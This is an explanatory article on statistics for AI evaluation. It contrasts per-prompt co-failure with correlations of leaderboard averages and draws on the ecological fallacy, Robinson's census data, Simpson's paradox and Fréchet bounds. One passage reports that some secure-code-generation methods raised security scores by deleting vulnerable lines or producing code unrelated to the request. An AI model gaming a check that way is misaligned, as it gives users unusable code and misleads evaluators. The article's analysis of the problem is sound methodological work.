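# Sample-level and model-level analysis in AI evaluation: what average scores can say about failures on the same prompt

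## Two questions about two kinds of failure

To evaluate a language model, testers give it a fixed set of inputs, called prompts, and score its responses, often on more than one property. They may check whether a chatbot's answer helps someone do harm and whether it is true, or whether a coding assistant's program works and whether an attacker could exploit it. Each property is a *dimension* of the evaluation. When there are two dimensions, a response can fail on one, both, or neither.

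*Sample-level* analysis uses individual prompts and responses to test whether a model's unsafe responses are also more likely to be false. *Model-level* analysis uses average scores to test whether models with worse safety scores also have worse truthfulness scores. The two correlations can differ in size and even in sign. A company that shows a model's output to users without review needs the sample-level result, because each user receives one response, not an average. Someone choosing among models, or checking whether a second benchmark (a standard set of prompts with a scoring rule) would rank them differently from the first, needs the model-level result.

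### The table behind a score

The complete record of an evaluation is a table of models by prompts by dimensions. Each cell holds a 1 if the model's response to that prompt failed on that dimension and a 0 if it passed. The grader may be a program, a person or another model. If the testers collected five responses to each prompt, each cell holds five digits. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and built a models-by-prompts table for every benchmark with right-or-wrong scoring, but used 1 for a correct answer.

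Real tables often have missing cells. AIMS's *SORRY-Bench*, a Stanford lab's page about a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, covers 31 models, 450 prompts and 19 conditions, such as role play or a cipher. A full table would have about 265,000 cells, but human annotators labeled 7,200 responses.

Failure depends on the model as well as the prompt, so the table keeps the models instead of simply calling each prompt dangerous or harmless. Of the 509 prompts labeled malicious in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 159 drew a harmful response from exactly one of seven models, and only 18 drew one from all seven.

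A leaderboard score is the average of one model's cells on one dimension over all the prompts. If a model fails on safety on 20 of 100 prompts, its *failure rate* is 20% and the leaderboard shows 80, but you can't tell from the average which prompts those were. If the same model also scores 80 on truthfulness, its 20 false answers may be the same as its 20 unsafe ones or may be unrelated to them. Outsiders often get only the averages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses averages as its input because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks.

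### Measures for one model, and one for a group

For one model and two dimensions, the cells reduce to a two-by-two table of counts. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, supply a real case. They gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a set of 119 coding prompts with no instruction about security, collected five programs for each, and tested every program for function and for security. Of the programs, 84.7% passed the functional tests, 81.2% passed the security tests and 81.2% passed both. With 595 programs in all, those percentages fix every count:

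| | Fails security | Passes security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails function | 91 | 0 | 91 |
| Passes function | 21 | 483 | 504 |
| Total | 112 | 483 | 595 |

Of the 595 programs, 91 (15.3%) failed on function and 112 (18.8%) failed on security. *Co-failure* is failure on both dimensions, and its frequency is the *joint failure rate*, which here is also 15.3% (91 programs). A *conditional failure rate* is the share of failures on one dimension that are also failures on the other, so there are two. All of the programs that did not work were insecure, and 81% of the insecure programs did not work.

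Whether 15.3% is a lot depends on how much overlap chance alone would produce. The *independence baseline* is the joint failure rate expected if the two kinds of failure were unrelated, and it equals the product of their rates. Here that is 0.153 × 0.188, or 2.9%, so these failures coincided about five times as often as unrelated ones would. This check matters most when failures are common, because two unrelated failures that each occur on 50% of prompts will still occur together on about a quarter of them.

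The *phi coefficient* puts the same comparison on a scale from −1 to +1. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation, applied to two yes-or-no outcomes. Write $n_{11}$ for the number of double failures, $n_{00}$ for the double passes, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ for the failures on one dimension only. Then

$$\varphi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}} = \frac{j - ab}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}}$$

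where $a$ and $b$ are the two failure rates and $j$ is the joint failure rate. The numerator on the right is the distance from the independence baseline. For the Sonnet programs phi comes to 0.88. It falls short of 1 even though no program failed on function alone, because phi reaches +1 only when the two sets of failures are identical, and that requires equal failure rates. For a model that never fails on one of the dimensions, or always does, the denominator is zero and phi has no value.

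All of these measures describe one model. The *correlation across models* describes a group. Take each model $m$, with failure rates $a_m$ and $b_m$, and correlate the two lists of rates:

$$r = \frac{\sum_m (a_m - \bar a)(b_m - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_m (a_m - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_m (b_m - \bar b)^2}}$$

The bars mark averages over the models. The formula has no terms for single prompts because the testers had already combined the prompts into rates. *OpinSummEval* (2023) describes the same method for comparing two automatic measures of summary quality, which is to average each measure over the documents and then correlate the averages across models. Desai and colleagues correlate the models' ranks instead of their scores.

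Researchers who study machine translation and summarization call this a system-level correlation, as opposed to a segment-level one, and have long known that the two can differ. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that the translation score BLEU correlated with human judgment at above 0.9 across systems translating into English, but at below 0.5 across single segments. The survey *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes similar gaps in several other studies.

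Their term "sample-level" is easy to misread. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025) computes "sample-level" correlations by correlating scores across systems within each document, then averaging over documents. This compares different models on the same prompt, whereas sample-level analysis of co-failure holds the model fixed and varies the prompt.

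### Five models, two arrangements of failures

Suppose five models each answer the same 100 prompts once. Their failure rates on safety are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, and each model has the same failure rate on truthfulness as on safety. Number the prompts from 1 to 100. Let every model's safety failures start at prompt 1 and run upward, and let its truthfulness failures start at prompt 100 and run downward. Model A is then unsafe on prompts 1 to 10 and untruthful on prompts 91 to 100. Model E is unsafe on prompts 1 to 50 and untruthful on 51 to 100. Even there the two sets only touch. With 100 prompts, counts and percentages are the same numbers:

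| Model | Safety failures | Truthfulness failures | Co-failures | Independence baseline | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | −0.11 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 4 | −0.25 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 0 | 9 | −0.43 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 0 | 16 | −0.67 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 0 | 25 | −1.00 |

The two lists of failure rates are identical, so the correlation across models is +1, yet no model gives an answer that is both unsafe and false. Model E is the worst on both dimensions, but all of its unsafe answers are true. A reader who saw only the leaderboard might well guess that they were false.

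Now reverse the order of the truthfulness rates, so that the safest model is the least truthful, and let both sets of failures start at prompt 1. The smaller set then lies entirely inside the larger one:

| Model | Safety failures | Truthfulness failures | Co-failures | Independence baseline | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 20 | 8 | 0.61 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 9 | 1.00 |
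| D | 40 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 0.61 |
| E | 50 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |

Across the models, each extra point of failure on safety goes with one point less of failure on truthfulness, so the correlation is −1. Yet each model's co-failure rate equals its rate of the rarer failure, which is the highest it can be. Inferring from the −1 that unsafe answers tend to be truthful would be wrong for all five models. Statisticians call this the *ecological fallacy*, which means inferring a relation among individual cases from a relation among group averages.

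Model C fails 30% of the time on safety and 30% on truthfulness in both arrangements, so its leaderboard entries are the same, but the two arrangements would be very different products for a user. With disjoint failures, 60 of its 100 answers are either unsafe or false, and none is both. With nested failures, 30 answers are both unsafe and false, and the other 70 are neither.

### The same prompt and the same response

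In the example, each model answered each prompt once. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a good response one time and a bad one the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Depending on the model, the response's label (refusal, partial help or full compliance) changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the prompts. Even at temperature 0, where the choice of words should involve no randomness, the label changed between seeds for 5 to 12% of the prompts, in some cases only because the grader was inconsistent.

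A cell of the table is therefore better thought of as a probability. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) defines it as the chance that one response fails, for a fixed model, prompt and temperature, and estimates it by the share of failures among repeated responses. Broadwater notes that safety benchmarks typically take one response per prompt. If both graders score that response, failure on the same prompt is the same as failure in the same response.

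The two questions can have different answers when a model gives more than one response to a prompt. For example, a model might give an unsafe but true answer half the time and a safe but false answer the other half. The prompt then has a 50% failure rate on each dimension. If the testers grade one response for safety and a separately drawn one for truthfulness, they will record a co-failure on this prompt a quarter of the time, even though no single response fails on both. In general, let prompt $i$ have failure probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$ on the two dimensions, and let $s_i$ be the probability that one response fails on both. Separate draws estimate the average of $p_i q_i$ over the prompts. Estimating the average of $s_i$ requires scoring the same response on both dimensions.

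Something close to this happened on one of Al Mamun and Uddin's coding prompts, which asks for a function that stores user-supplied values in the header of a web response. Given the plain prompt, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote five programs that worked but let an attacker inject extra header lines. When the researchers added descriptions of known software weaknesses to the prompt, four of the next five programs blocked the attack but rejected valid input. The task thus produced failures of both security and functionality, but none of these nine programs failed on both.

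Research on generated code has adopted the stricter, same-response standard. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced one measure for the chance that a program is both correct and secure, and another for the chance that a correct program is secure. These correspond to the joint and conditional failure rates, but count passes instead of failures. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) reports the same two measures.

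### Benchmarks with no prompts in common

Measuring co-failure requires two grades on the same prompt. If a safety benchmark and a truthfulness benchmark share no prompts, the two-by-two table is empty. The joint failure rate is then undefined rather than zero, because there are no prompts to divide by, and the conditional rates and phi are also undefined. Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the failures are independent, so the product does not measure co-failure. If the benchmarks share some prompts, co-failure can be measured only on those prompts.

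The correlation across models can still be computed when two benchmarks have quite different questions, because it only requires testing the same models on both. Desai and colleagues can therefore relate a test of social bias to tests of reasoning.

For several years, most studies of secure code generation were in this position. As Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, researchers measured security on one set of prompts and function on another. They did so because most security prompts came without functional tests, and the usual functional prompts were too simple to provoke security flaws. As a result, nobody could say whether the secure programs worked. When Dai and colleagues ran both checks on the same programs, they found that some methods gained security by deleting the vulnerable lines or by producing code unrelated to the request.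 In one case, only the import lines and a function declaration remained, in which no security test could find a flaw. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains more generally that a program that just returns a constant may never reach the operation an attacker would exploit.

The difference can be large. Fu and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to write safer code. On the older measure, the share of distinct, compiling programs that are secure, it scored 71.91%, about 18 percentage points higher than before that training. By comparison, 29.14% of its programs were both secure and correct, about 3 points higher than before the training.

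## Why the two correlations can disagree

Social scientists faced this problem long before language models existed. They often wanted to know about individuals but had figures for the states or districts where those people lived, and they used those figures instead. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the warning against this to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1939. The paper that made the warning famous appeared in 1950.

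### Illiteracy in the 1930 census

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson used 1930 US census data on 97 million people aged ten and over. He computed each correlation across people, across the 48 states, and across the Census Bureau's nine divisions of states. For people, the correlation is the phi coefficient of a two-by-two table. For states and divisions, it is the correlation between two percentages, which Robinson called an *ecological correlation*.

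| Correlation of illiteracy with | Persons | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The correlations for race all have the same sign, but the one across divisions is more than four times the one across persons. The correlations for foreign birth change sign. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country (9.9% against 3.1%), yet states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Starmans (2018) reports in *Expeditie Robinson* that the sociologist Manfred te Grotenhuis found small errors in the paper. With the correct state data, the foreign-birth correlation across states is −0.46 instead of −0.53, so the sign still reverses.

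Robinson explains the disagreement arithmetically. A state's percentages come from the row and column totals of its two-by-two table, and many different sets of four cells have the same totals. The ecological correlation depends only on the totals, while the correlation across persons depends on the cells. Similarly, a leaderboard gives each model's two failure rates but not how often both failures occur on the same prompt.

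That explains how the two correlations can differ, but not why the sign reversed here. The likely reason is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the people born in the country were more literate. To see how this works, write a state's illiteracy rate as

$$Y = X W_1 + (1 - X) W_2$$

where $X$ is the share of residents who are foreign-born, $W_1$ is the illiteracy rate among them and $W_2$ is the rate among everyone else. A dataset of the 1930 figures for white residents, which RDocumentation's *forgnlit30* describes, has a column for each of the four quantities. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ were the same in every state, states with more immigrants would have more illiteracy, because $W_1$ is the larger rate. But $W_2$ varied.

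In each of two hypothetical states, 10% of immigrants are illiterate. In the first, immigrants are 1% of the population and 8% of other residents are illiterate, so the state's illiteracy rate is 8.0%. In the second, immigrants are 25% of the population and 1% of other residents are illiterate, so the rate is 3.3%. Immigrants are more likely than other residents to be illiterate in both states, yet the state with the larger share of immigrants has less than half the other's illiteracy rate.

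The correlation between race and illiteracy also varies by region. Phi is 0.203 for the whole country but below 0.04 in each of the four divisions, out of nine, for which Robinson printed the tables: New England, the Middle Atlantic, the East North Central and the Pacific. In these four divisions together, 4.1% of Black residents and 2.7% of white residents were illiterate. In the other five, which include the whole South, the rates work out to 19.2% and 2.9%.

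The size of the groups also affects the result. Both ecological correlations are stronger for divisions than for states, and Robinson shows that this usually happens when small areas are merged into larger ones. Similarly, averaging the scores of related models and then correlating the families should give a stronger correlation than correlating the individual models.

### Groups as a subject in their own right

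Robinson argued that ecological correlations, which are correlations between groups, cannot stand in for individual ones, and few have disputed that. But he also assumed that researchers compute them only because they lack data on individuals. Starmans finds this assumption odd in a sociology journal, since sociologists from Émile Durkheim onward had treated institutions and other groups as real objects of study.

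*An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods* describes how the paper led to a collapse in research on aggregate data, to which the spread of surveys of individuals also contributed. In epidemiology, according to *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, the paper's warning became "individualistic primacy", the belief that associations among individuals are inherently closer to the truth than associations among groups.

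In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the same census with a multilevel model, a regression with terms for both individuals and states. The model predicted the odds that a person was illiterate from their race, their birthplace and whether their state had Jim Crow laws segregating its schools. Illiteracy varied a good deal between states, and the mix of people in each state did not explain this variation. Accounting for the state considerably weakened the individual-level associations. The segregation laws were strongly associated with illiteracy, most of all for Black residents.

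According to a Harvard Medical School article about the reanalysis, white residents of the segregating states also had higher illiteracy. An analysis of individuals that left out the state would miss this, a mistake Subramanian and colleagues call the *individualistic fallacy*. They accepted Robinson's arithmetic, which Subramanian called "flawless", but objected to the conclusion that only individual data are worth analyzing.

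The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, who wrote a commentary on the reanalysis, gave an example in which both levels are informative. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did better in regions with more Black residents, although surveys found that Black voters were less likely to vote for him. Firebaugh needed both the regional results and the surveys to conclude that other voters must have been more likely to choose Wallace when they lived in areas with more Black residents.

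Training affects all of a language model's responses, roughly as a law applies throughout a state. If one developer's training reduces both unsafe and false answers, its models will have better averages on both dimensions, even if the remaining failures never occur on the same prompt. The correlation across models is the right one to check for such an effect, but it is weak evidence of a cause. Training methods are not randomly assigned to developers, just as segregation laws were not randomly assigned to states, so models trained with one method will usually also differ from others in size, data and budget.

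### Splitting the covariance

Robinson published an equation that links the two correlations. It is easiest to derive for covariances, which, unlike correlations, add up. For two yes-or-no outcomes, the covariance is the joint failure rate minus the independence baseline. This difference is also the numerator of phi.

For model $m$ and prompt $i$, let $p_{mi}$ and $q_{mi}$ be the chances that a response fails on the first and second dimension, and $s_{mi}$ the chance that one response fails on both. Averaging these over prompts gives the model's failure rates $a_m$ and $b_m$ and its joint failure rate $j_m$. Averaging again over models gives $\bar a$, $\bar b$ and $\bar j$. Now pool the responses of all the models, assuming that each model gave the same number of responses to each prompt. The pooled covariance is $\bar j - \bar a \bar b$. Subtracting two intermediate averages and adding them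 back gives

$$\bar j - \bar a \bar b \;=\; \big(\overline{a_m b_m} - \bar a \bar b\big) \;+\; \big(\overline{p_{mi} q_{mi}} - \overline{a_m b_m}\big) \;+\; \big(\bar j - \overline{p_{mi} q_{mi}}\big)$$

where a long bar means an average over every model, or over every model and prompt. Each bracket on the right is itself a covariance or an average of covariances:

- The first is the covariance of the average scores across models.
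- The second is the covariance across prompts within a model, averaged over the models. It is positive when the prompts that tend to draw unsafe answers also tend to draw false ones.
- The third is the covariance across responses to one prompt, averaged over all models and prompts. It is negative if a model tends to answer a prompt either unsafely and truthfully or safely and falsely.

The identity holds exactly when the numbers of responses are equal; otherwise, the averages need weights. With only one response per prompt, the second and third terms cannot be separated, but their sum can still be computed. This sum is the average over models of $j_m - a_m b_m$, each model's deviation from its own independence baseline, and it measures the sample-level relationship. The first term measures the model-level relationship and is the only term that can be computed from leaderboard scores alone.

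Nothing in the algebra connects the first term to the other two, so they can have opposite signs. They do in both versions of the five-model example. There each prompt has one fixed outcome, so the covariance across responses is zero and everything within a model comes from its prompts:

| Arrangement of failures | Between models | Within models | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | +0.02 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
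| Nested | −0.02 | +0.11 | +0.09 |

In the disjoint version, both lists of failure rates are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their covariance is the variance of those five numbers, 0.02. No model has any co-failures, so each lies below its baseline by the full baseline amount. These amounts are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.25, which average 0.11. In the nested version, the five models lie above their baselines by 0.05, 0.12, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.05, which also average 0.11.

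A correlation of +1 between the averages thus corresponds to a covariance of only 0.02. The reason is that a correlation compares a covariance with the variation available at its own level, and the models' averages vary much less than single responses do. The overall failure rate in the example is 0.3, so the variance of the pooled outcomes is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Less than a tenth of that lies between models. Rearranged, Robinson's equation takes this into account:

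$$r = \eta_X \eta_Y \, r_B + \sqrt{1 - \eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1 - \eta_Y^2}\; r_W$$

Here $r$ is the pooled correlation, $r_B$ is the correlation between group averages, and $r_W$ is the correlation within groups after removing their averages. $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ are the shares of each outcome's variance that lie between groups. In the disjoint example, both shares are 0.095, $r_B$ is 1 and $r_W$ is −0.58, so $r$ is 0.095 × 1 + 0.905 × (−0.58), or −0.43. The perfect correlation across models has little effect on $r$ because only 9.5% of each outcome's variance lies between models.

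Robinson used the equation to argue that ecological correlations will normally be larger than individual ones. He showed that this holds as long as the correlation within areas is no larger than the correlation in the whole population, and he thought all the available evidence supported that condition. His own second example does not meet it. The overall correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy is 0.118 and the part between divisions is negative, so the correlation within divisions must be above 0.118. The equation is a safer guide than the rule of thumb, and comparing the levels in a given dataset requires measuring both.

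### Simpson's paradox

Kurz calls the ecological fallacy a close relative of Simpson's paradox, and the two are easy to confuse. In Simpson's paradox, two outcomes are related in one direction within every group and in the opposite direction when the groups are pooled. The researcher has all the individual records, and the reversal comes from pooling them.

Suppose a weak model and a strong one each answer the same 100 prompts once:

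| | Safety failures | Truthfulness failures | Co-failures | Independence baseline | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 80 | 80 | 60 | 64 | −0.25 |
| Strong model | 20 | 20 | 0 | 4 | −0.25 |
| Both, 200 responses | 100 | 100 | 60 | 50 | +0.20 |

For each model, an unsafe answer is less likely to be false than a safe one. The weak model's answers are false 75% of the time when unsafe and 100% of the time when safe. For the strong model, the figures are 0% and 25%. But in the pooled responses, 60% of the unsafe answers are false and only 40% of the safe ones, because most of the unsafe answers came from the weak model, whose answers are usually false whether safe or unsafe. The covariance is +0.09 between the models and −0.04 within them, for a total of +0.05.

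Simpson's paradox is a conflict between the pooled covariance and the covariance within groups. The ecological fallacy is drawing a conclusion about individuals from the covariance between groups. Either can occur without the other. In the disjoint five-model example, someone who infers from the leaderboard that unsafe answers tend to be false commits the ecological fallacy, but there is no Simpson's paradox because the pooled covariance and the covariance within every model are both negative.

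Simpson's paradox can arise even with a complete set of graded responses. If a researcher computes one phi coefficient over the pooled responses of thirty models, the data are sample-level, but the coefficient also reflects differences between the models. Computing phi separately for each model avoids this, as does subtracting each model's own failure rates before pooling.

### Between persons and within a person

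Psychologists have debated a similar problem. Most of their studies measure many people once and look at how traits vary from person to person, but their theories are often about what happens within one person, such as whether someone who feels more afraid than usual will also avoid things more. According to *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, Peter Molenaar was apparently the first to connect this problem to *ergodicity*, a concept from physics.

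*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* explains ergodicity with a spreadsheet that has 100 people as rows and 100 occasions as columns. If a process is ergodic, a statistic computed down one column (all the people on one occasion) matches the same statistic computed along one row (one person on all the occasions). For example, if smoking were ergodic and 20% of a population smoked, everyone would smoke for 20% of their life. A process is ergodic only if every person follows the same dynamical laws (homogeneity) and each person's statistical properties stay constant over time (stationarity).

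Real data often fail this test. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a 2018 study by Fisher and colleagues, who compared the two kinds of variation in six samples. The variance was up to four times as large within individuals as between them, and the average correlations within persons clearly differed from those between persons. Fear and avoidance were always positively correlated between persons, but within persons they were uncorrelated in one subgroup and negatively correlated for a small share of people, who seemed more likely to approach a situation when afraid. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* reports that people with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but when researchers followed 30 individuals, the relation between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

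Without ergodicity, the correlation structures between and within people are not guaranteed to match, but they may still resemble each other. In the fear example, only a small minority of people had negative correlations. *Statistics is not measurement* therefore goes further than the mathematics when it argues that, because people vary, change and develop, differences between them are uninformative about variation within them. The mathematical result is a reason to measure the within-person relation, but it does not show that a between-person result will usually mislead.

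In an AI evaluation, models take the place of people and prompts the place of occasions, so homogeneity would mean that all the models have the same chances of failing. If many identical models each answered their own random set of $n$ prompts once, their average scores would differ only by chance. The covariance of the two averages would be $(j - ab)/n$ and their variances would be $a(1-a)/n$ and $b(1-b)/n$. The $n$ cancels, so the correlation across models would equal phi, and we could learn from a leaderboard how failures coincide on single prompts. But people publish leaderboards to compare models that differ in size, training and skill, and these differences add a covariance between models that need not be related to phi. The two correlations may still agree in a particular case, but not because of ergodicity.

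The analogy is weaker for stationarity. A person's moods come in a fixed order and one day affects the next, while a tester can give a model prompts in any order and start a new conversation for each. The choice of prompts matters instead. A phi coefficient from medical questions describes how a model fails on medical questions, and the coefficient may be different for legal questions.

### Ten models in ten languages

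*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case in which removing the group averages changes the result. The researchers tested ten leading models on prompts written for ten countries, in each country's main language. One part of the benchmark has 450 disguised harmful requests per country, scored by attack success rate, the share that drew an unsafe answer. The other part has 100 everyday requests per country, each with a detail that breaks a local norm. One for Türkiye mentions throwing bread away, which people there consider disrespectful. This part is scored by cultural sensitivity, the share of relevant answers that recognized the problem. The researchers also gave the models 500 general-knowledge questions in every language.

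Ten models and ten languages make 100 combinations, each with an average score for knowledge, attack success and cultural sensitivity. Across the 100, knowledge correlated at −0.47 with attack success and at +0.84 with cultural sensitivity, so combinations with higher knowledge scores tended to be safer and, more strongly, more culturally sensitive. Choi and colleagues then removed the mean of each model and the mean of each language. The remaining differences show whether a model does better or worse on a language than expected, given its overall performance and how well all the models do on that language. The correlations weakened to −0.03 and +0.23.

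So the relation between knowledge and attack success came almost entirely from differences between models and between languages. The relation with cultural sensitivity remained but was much weaker. These adjusted correlations may be somewhat too low. Average knowledge scores ranged only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English, so removing the model and language means leaves little variation, and measurement error makes up a larger share of it.

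The two safety scores, attack success and cultural sensitivity, show the same pattern. Across the ten models they correlated at −0.74, so the models that resisted attacks better also tended to be more sensitive. Three open-weight models were largely responsible for this correlation. Among the other seven it was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Within single models, the correlation across the ten countries varied even in sign. It was −0.63 for Grok 4.20 and +0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

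The published scores allow the decomposition, with countries in place of prompts. With rates written as fractions, the covariance between models is −0.054 and the average covariance within a model is −0.001. Across countries, five of the ten models have a negative covariance and five have a positive one. A single country can change the sign of a model's correlation. Grok's correlation is −0.63, but it would be about +0.2 without the United States, where only 3.1% of attacks succeeded and the model noticed 56% of the cultural problems.

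Each of the 100 points is an average of hundreds of responses, and subtracting the model and language means still leaves a comparison of averages rather than of individual prompts. The result therefore does not show whether a model's unsafe answers are the ones in which it lacks knowledge or misses a local norm. Even the individual responses could not show this, because the harmful requests, everyday requests and knowledge questions are three separate sets of prompts.

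## What average scores alone can establish

A model's two failure rates limit how often both failures can occur on the same prompt, but they don't determine the exact rate. They always rule out some joint rates, and in certain cases they rule out most.

### The range that two failure rates allow

As before, let $a$ and $b$ be the two failure rates and $j$ the joint failure rate. Every co-failure is one of the safety failures and also one of the truthfulness failures, so $j$ cannot exceed either rate. To find the lower limit, count the prompts with at least one failure. The sum $a + b$ counts each co-failure twice, so the share of these prompts is $a + b - j$. That share cannot exceed 1, so $j$ must be at least $a + b - 1$. It also cannot be negative. Therefore

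$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\le\; j \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

These limits are the *Fréchet bounds*, named after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935, although they are implicit in George Boole's work of 1854. Two failure rates alone cannot give a narrower range. If 100 prompts are arranged in a row with the safety failures first, sliding an unbroken block of truthfulness failures along the row produces every whole-number overlap between the limits.

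| Safety failures | Truthfulness failures | Possible joint failure rate | Independence baseline | Possible phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 to 20% | 4% | −0.25 to 1.00 |
| 70% | 60% | 30 to 60% | 42% | −0.53 to 0.80 |
| 2% | 50% | 0 to 2% | 1% | −0.14 to 0.14 |

If two failures each occur on 20% of prompts, they may never occur on the same prompt, or they may always occur together. If they occur on 70% and 60% of prompts, there are 130 failures per 100 prompts, so at least 30% of prompts must have both. If they occur on 2% and 50%, at most 2% of prompts can have both.

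The width of the range is the smallest of $a$, $b$, $1-a$ and $1-b$, so it is at most 50 percentage points, reached only when both rates are 50%. The averages are informative when failures are very common or one kind is very rare. They are much less informative for a model that fails on a fifth or a third of the prompts on each dimension.

Average scores can limit the joint rate to a narrow range and still leave a conditional rate unconstrained. If 2% of answers are unsafe and 50% are false, a company can be sure that at most 2% are both, which may be all it needs to know. But the share of unsafe answers that are false could be anything from 0 to 100%.

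The averages also never show whether the failures coincide more often than chance would predict. The independence baseline $ab$ always lies within the bounds because it cannot exceed $a$ or $b$, and it exceeds $a + b - 1$ by $(1-a)(1-b)$, which cannot be negative. Phi can therefore be negative, zero or positive unless one of the rates is 0 or 100%. In the two five-model examples, every model is at the bottom of its range when the failures are disjoint and at the top when they are nested.

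### Subtotals by category

If the testers also publish failure rates for each category of prompt, a reader can apply the bounds to every category and add up the results. Suppose a benchmark has two categories of 50 prompts each, and a model gives 45 unsafe answers and 45 false answers in all. The totals alone allow anything from 0 to 45 co-failures. Here are three ways the failures might be split between the categories:

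| | Category one: unsafe, false | Category two: unsafe, false | Possible co-failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate categories | 45, 0 | 0, 45 | 0 |
| Same category | 45, 45 | 0, 0 | 40 to 45 |
| Spread evenly | 23, 22 | 22, 23 | 0 to 44 |

If all the unsafe answers are in category one and all the false ones are in category two, no answer can be both. If 45 of the 50 prompts in category one get unsafe answers and 45 get false ones, at least 40 get answers that are both, because each kind of failure is absent from only five prompts. Splitting each kind of failure evenly between the categories narrows the possible range of co-failures by only one.

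The upper limit falls only if safety failures are rarer than truthfulness failures in some categories and more common in others. The lower limit rises above zero if the two failure rates add up to more than 100% in at least one category. Categories are therefore most useful when they separate the prompts on which a model usually fails from those on which it rarely does. If every prompt is its own category, the subtotals are the item-level data.

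Subtotals can also show whether phi is positive or negative, which the overall averages cannot. The independence baseline for the whole benchmark is about 20 co-failures. When both kinds of failure are in the same category, there are at least 40, so phi is at least 0.80. But this shows only that the failures are concentrated in that category. The baseline within the category is 40.5, and the possible number of co-failures ranges from 40 to 45, so an unsafe answer there may be no more likely to be false than a safe one.

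According to the political scientist Gary King's *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), election researchers had wrongly concluded that bounds were usually too wide to be useful, partly because they computed them from the totals for a whole electoral district. Computing bounds from each precinct's subtotals and then averaging them gives a narrower range for the district.

### Recovering the joint rate exactly

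One more published number can replace the range with an exact answer. If $u$ is the share of prompts with at least one failure, then $u = a + b - j$, so

$$j = a + b - u$$

For example, if 20% of answers are unsafe, 20% are false and 35% have at least one of the two faults ($u$), then 5% have both ($j$). The share with neither fault, here 65%, gives the same information because it is $1 - u$. Together with the two separate rates, $j$ determines the whole two-by-two table, including phi and both conditional rates. Studies of generated code give readers this information when they report the share of programs that are both correct and secure alongside the two separate rates.

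All three numbers must describe the same responses. Rounding also matters when co-failures are rare. If each number is rounded to a whole percent, each can be off by half a point, and the calculated joint rate by as much as 1.5 points. A calculated rate of 1% is then possible even if there were no co-failures.

The calculation works only for exactly two dimensions. If testers grade safety, truthfulness and politeness but publish only the share of answers that pass all three, a reader cannot work out how many answers were both unsafe and false, because an answer not counted in that share may have failed on politeness alone.

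### Regression across many groups

So far, each calculation has used one model's scores. Other models' scores do not narrow that model's bounds unless we assume that the models have something in common. Election researchers have tried several such assumptions. Public records may show how many Hispanic voters a precinct has and how many votes a candidate received there, but ballots are secret, so the records do not show how many of those votes came from Hispanic voters. Models on a leaderboard are like precincts in this respect, because their average scores show how many answers were unsafe and how many were false, but not how many were both.

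For model $m$, let $c_m$ be the share of unsafe answers that are false, and $d_m$ the share of safe answers that are false. Then

$$b_m = a_m c_m + (1 - a_m)\, d_m$$

which has the same form as the equation for a state's illiteracy rate. The leaderboard shows $a_m$ and $b_m$. The joint failure rate is $a_m c_m$, so anyone who knew $c_m$ could calculate it.

In 1953, Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out that the totals limit $c_m$ even with no assumptions. Their bounds are the Fréchet bounds divided by $a_m$:

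$$\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{a_m + b_m - 1}{a_m}\right) \;\le\; c_m \;\le\; \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{b_m}{a_m}\right)$$

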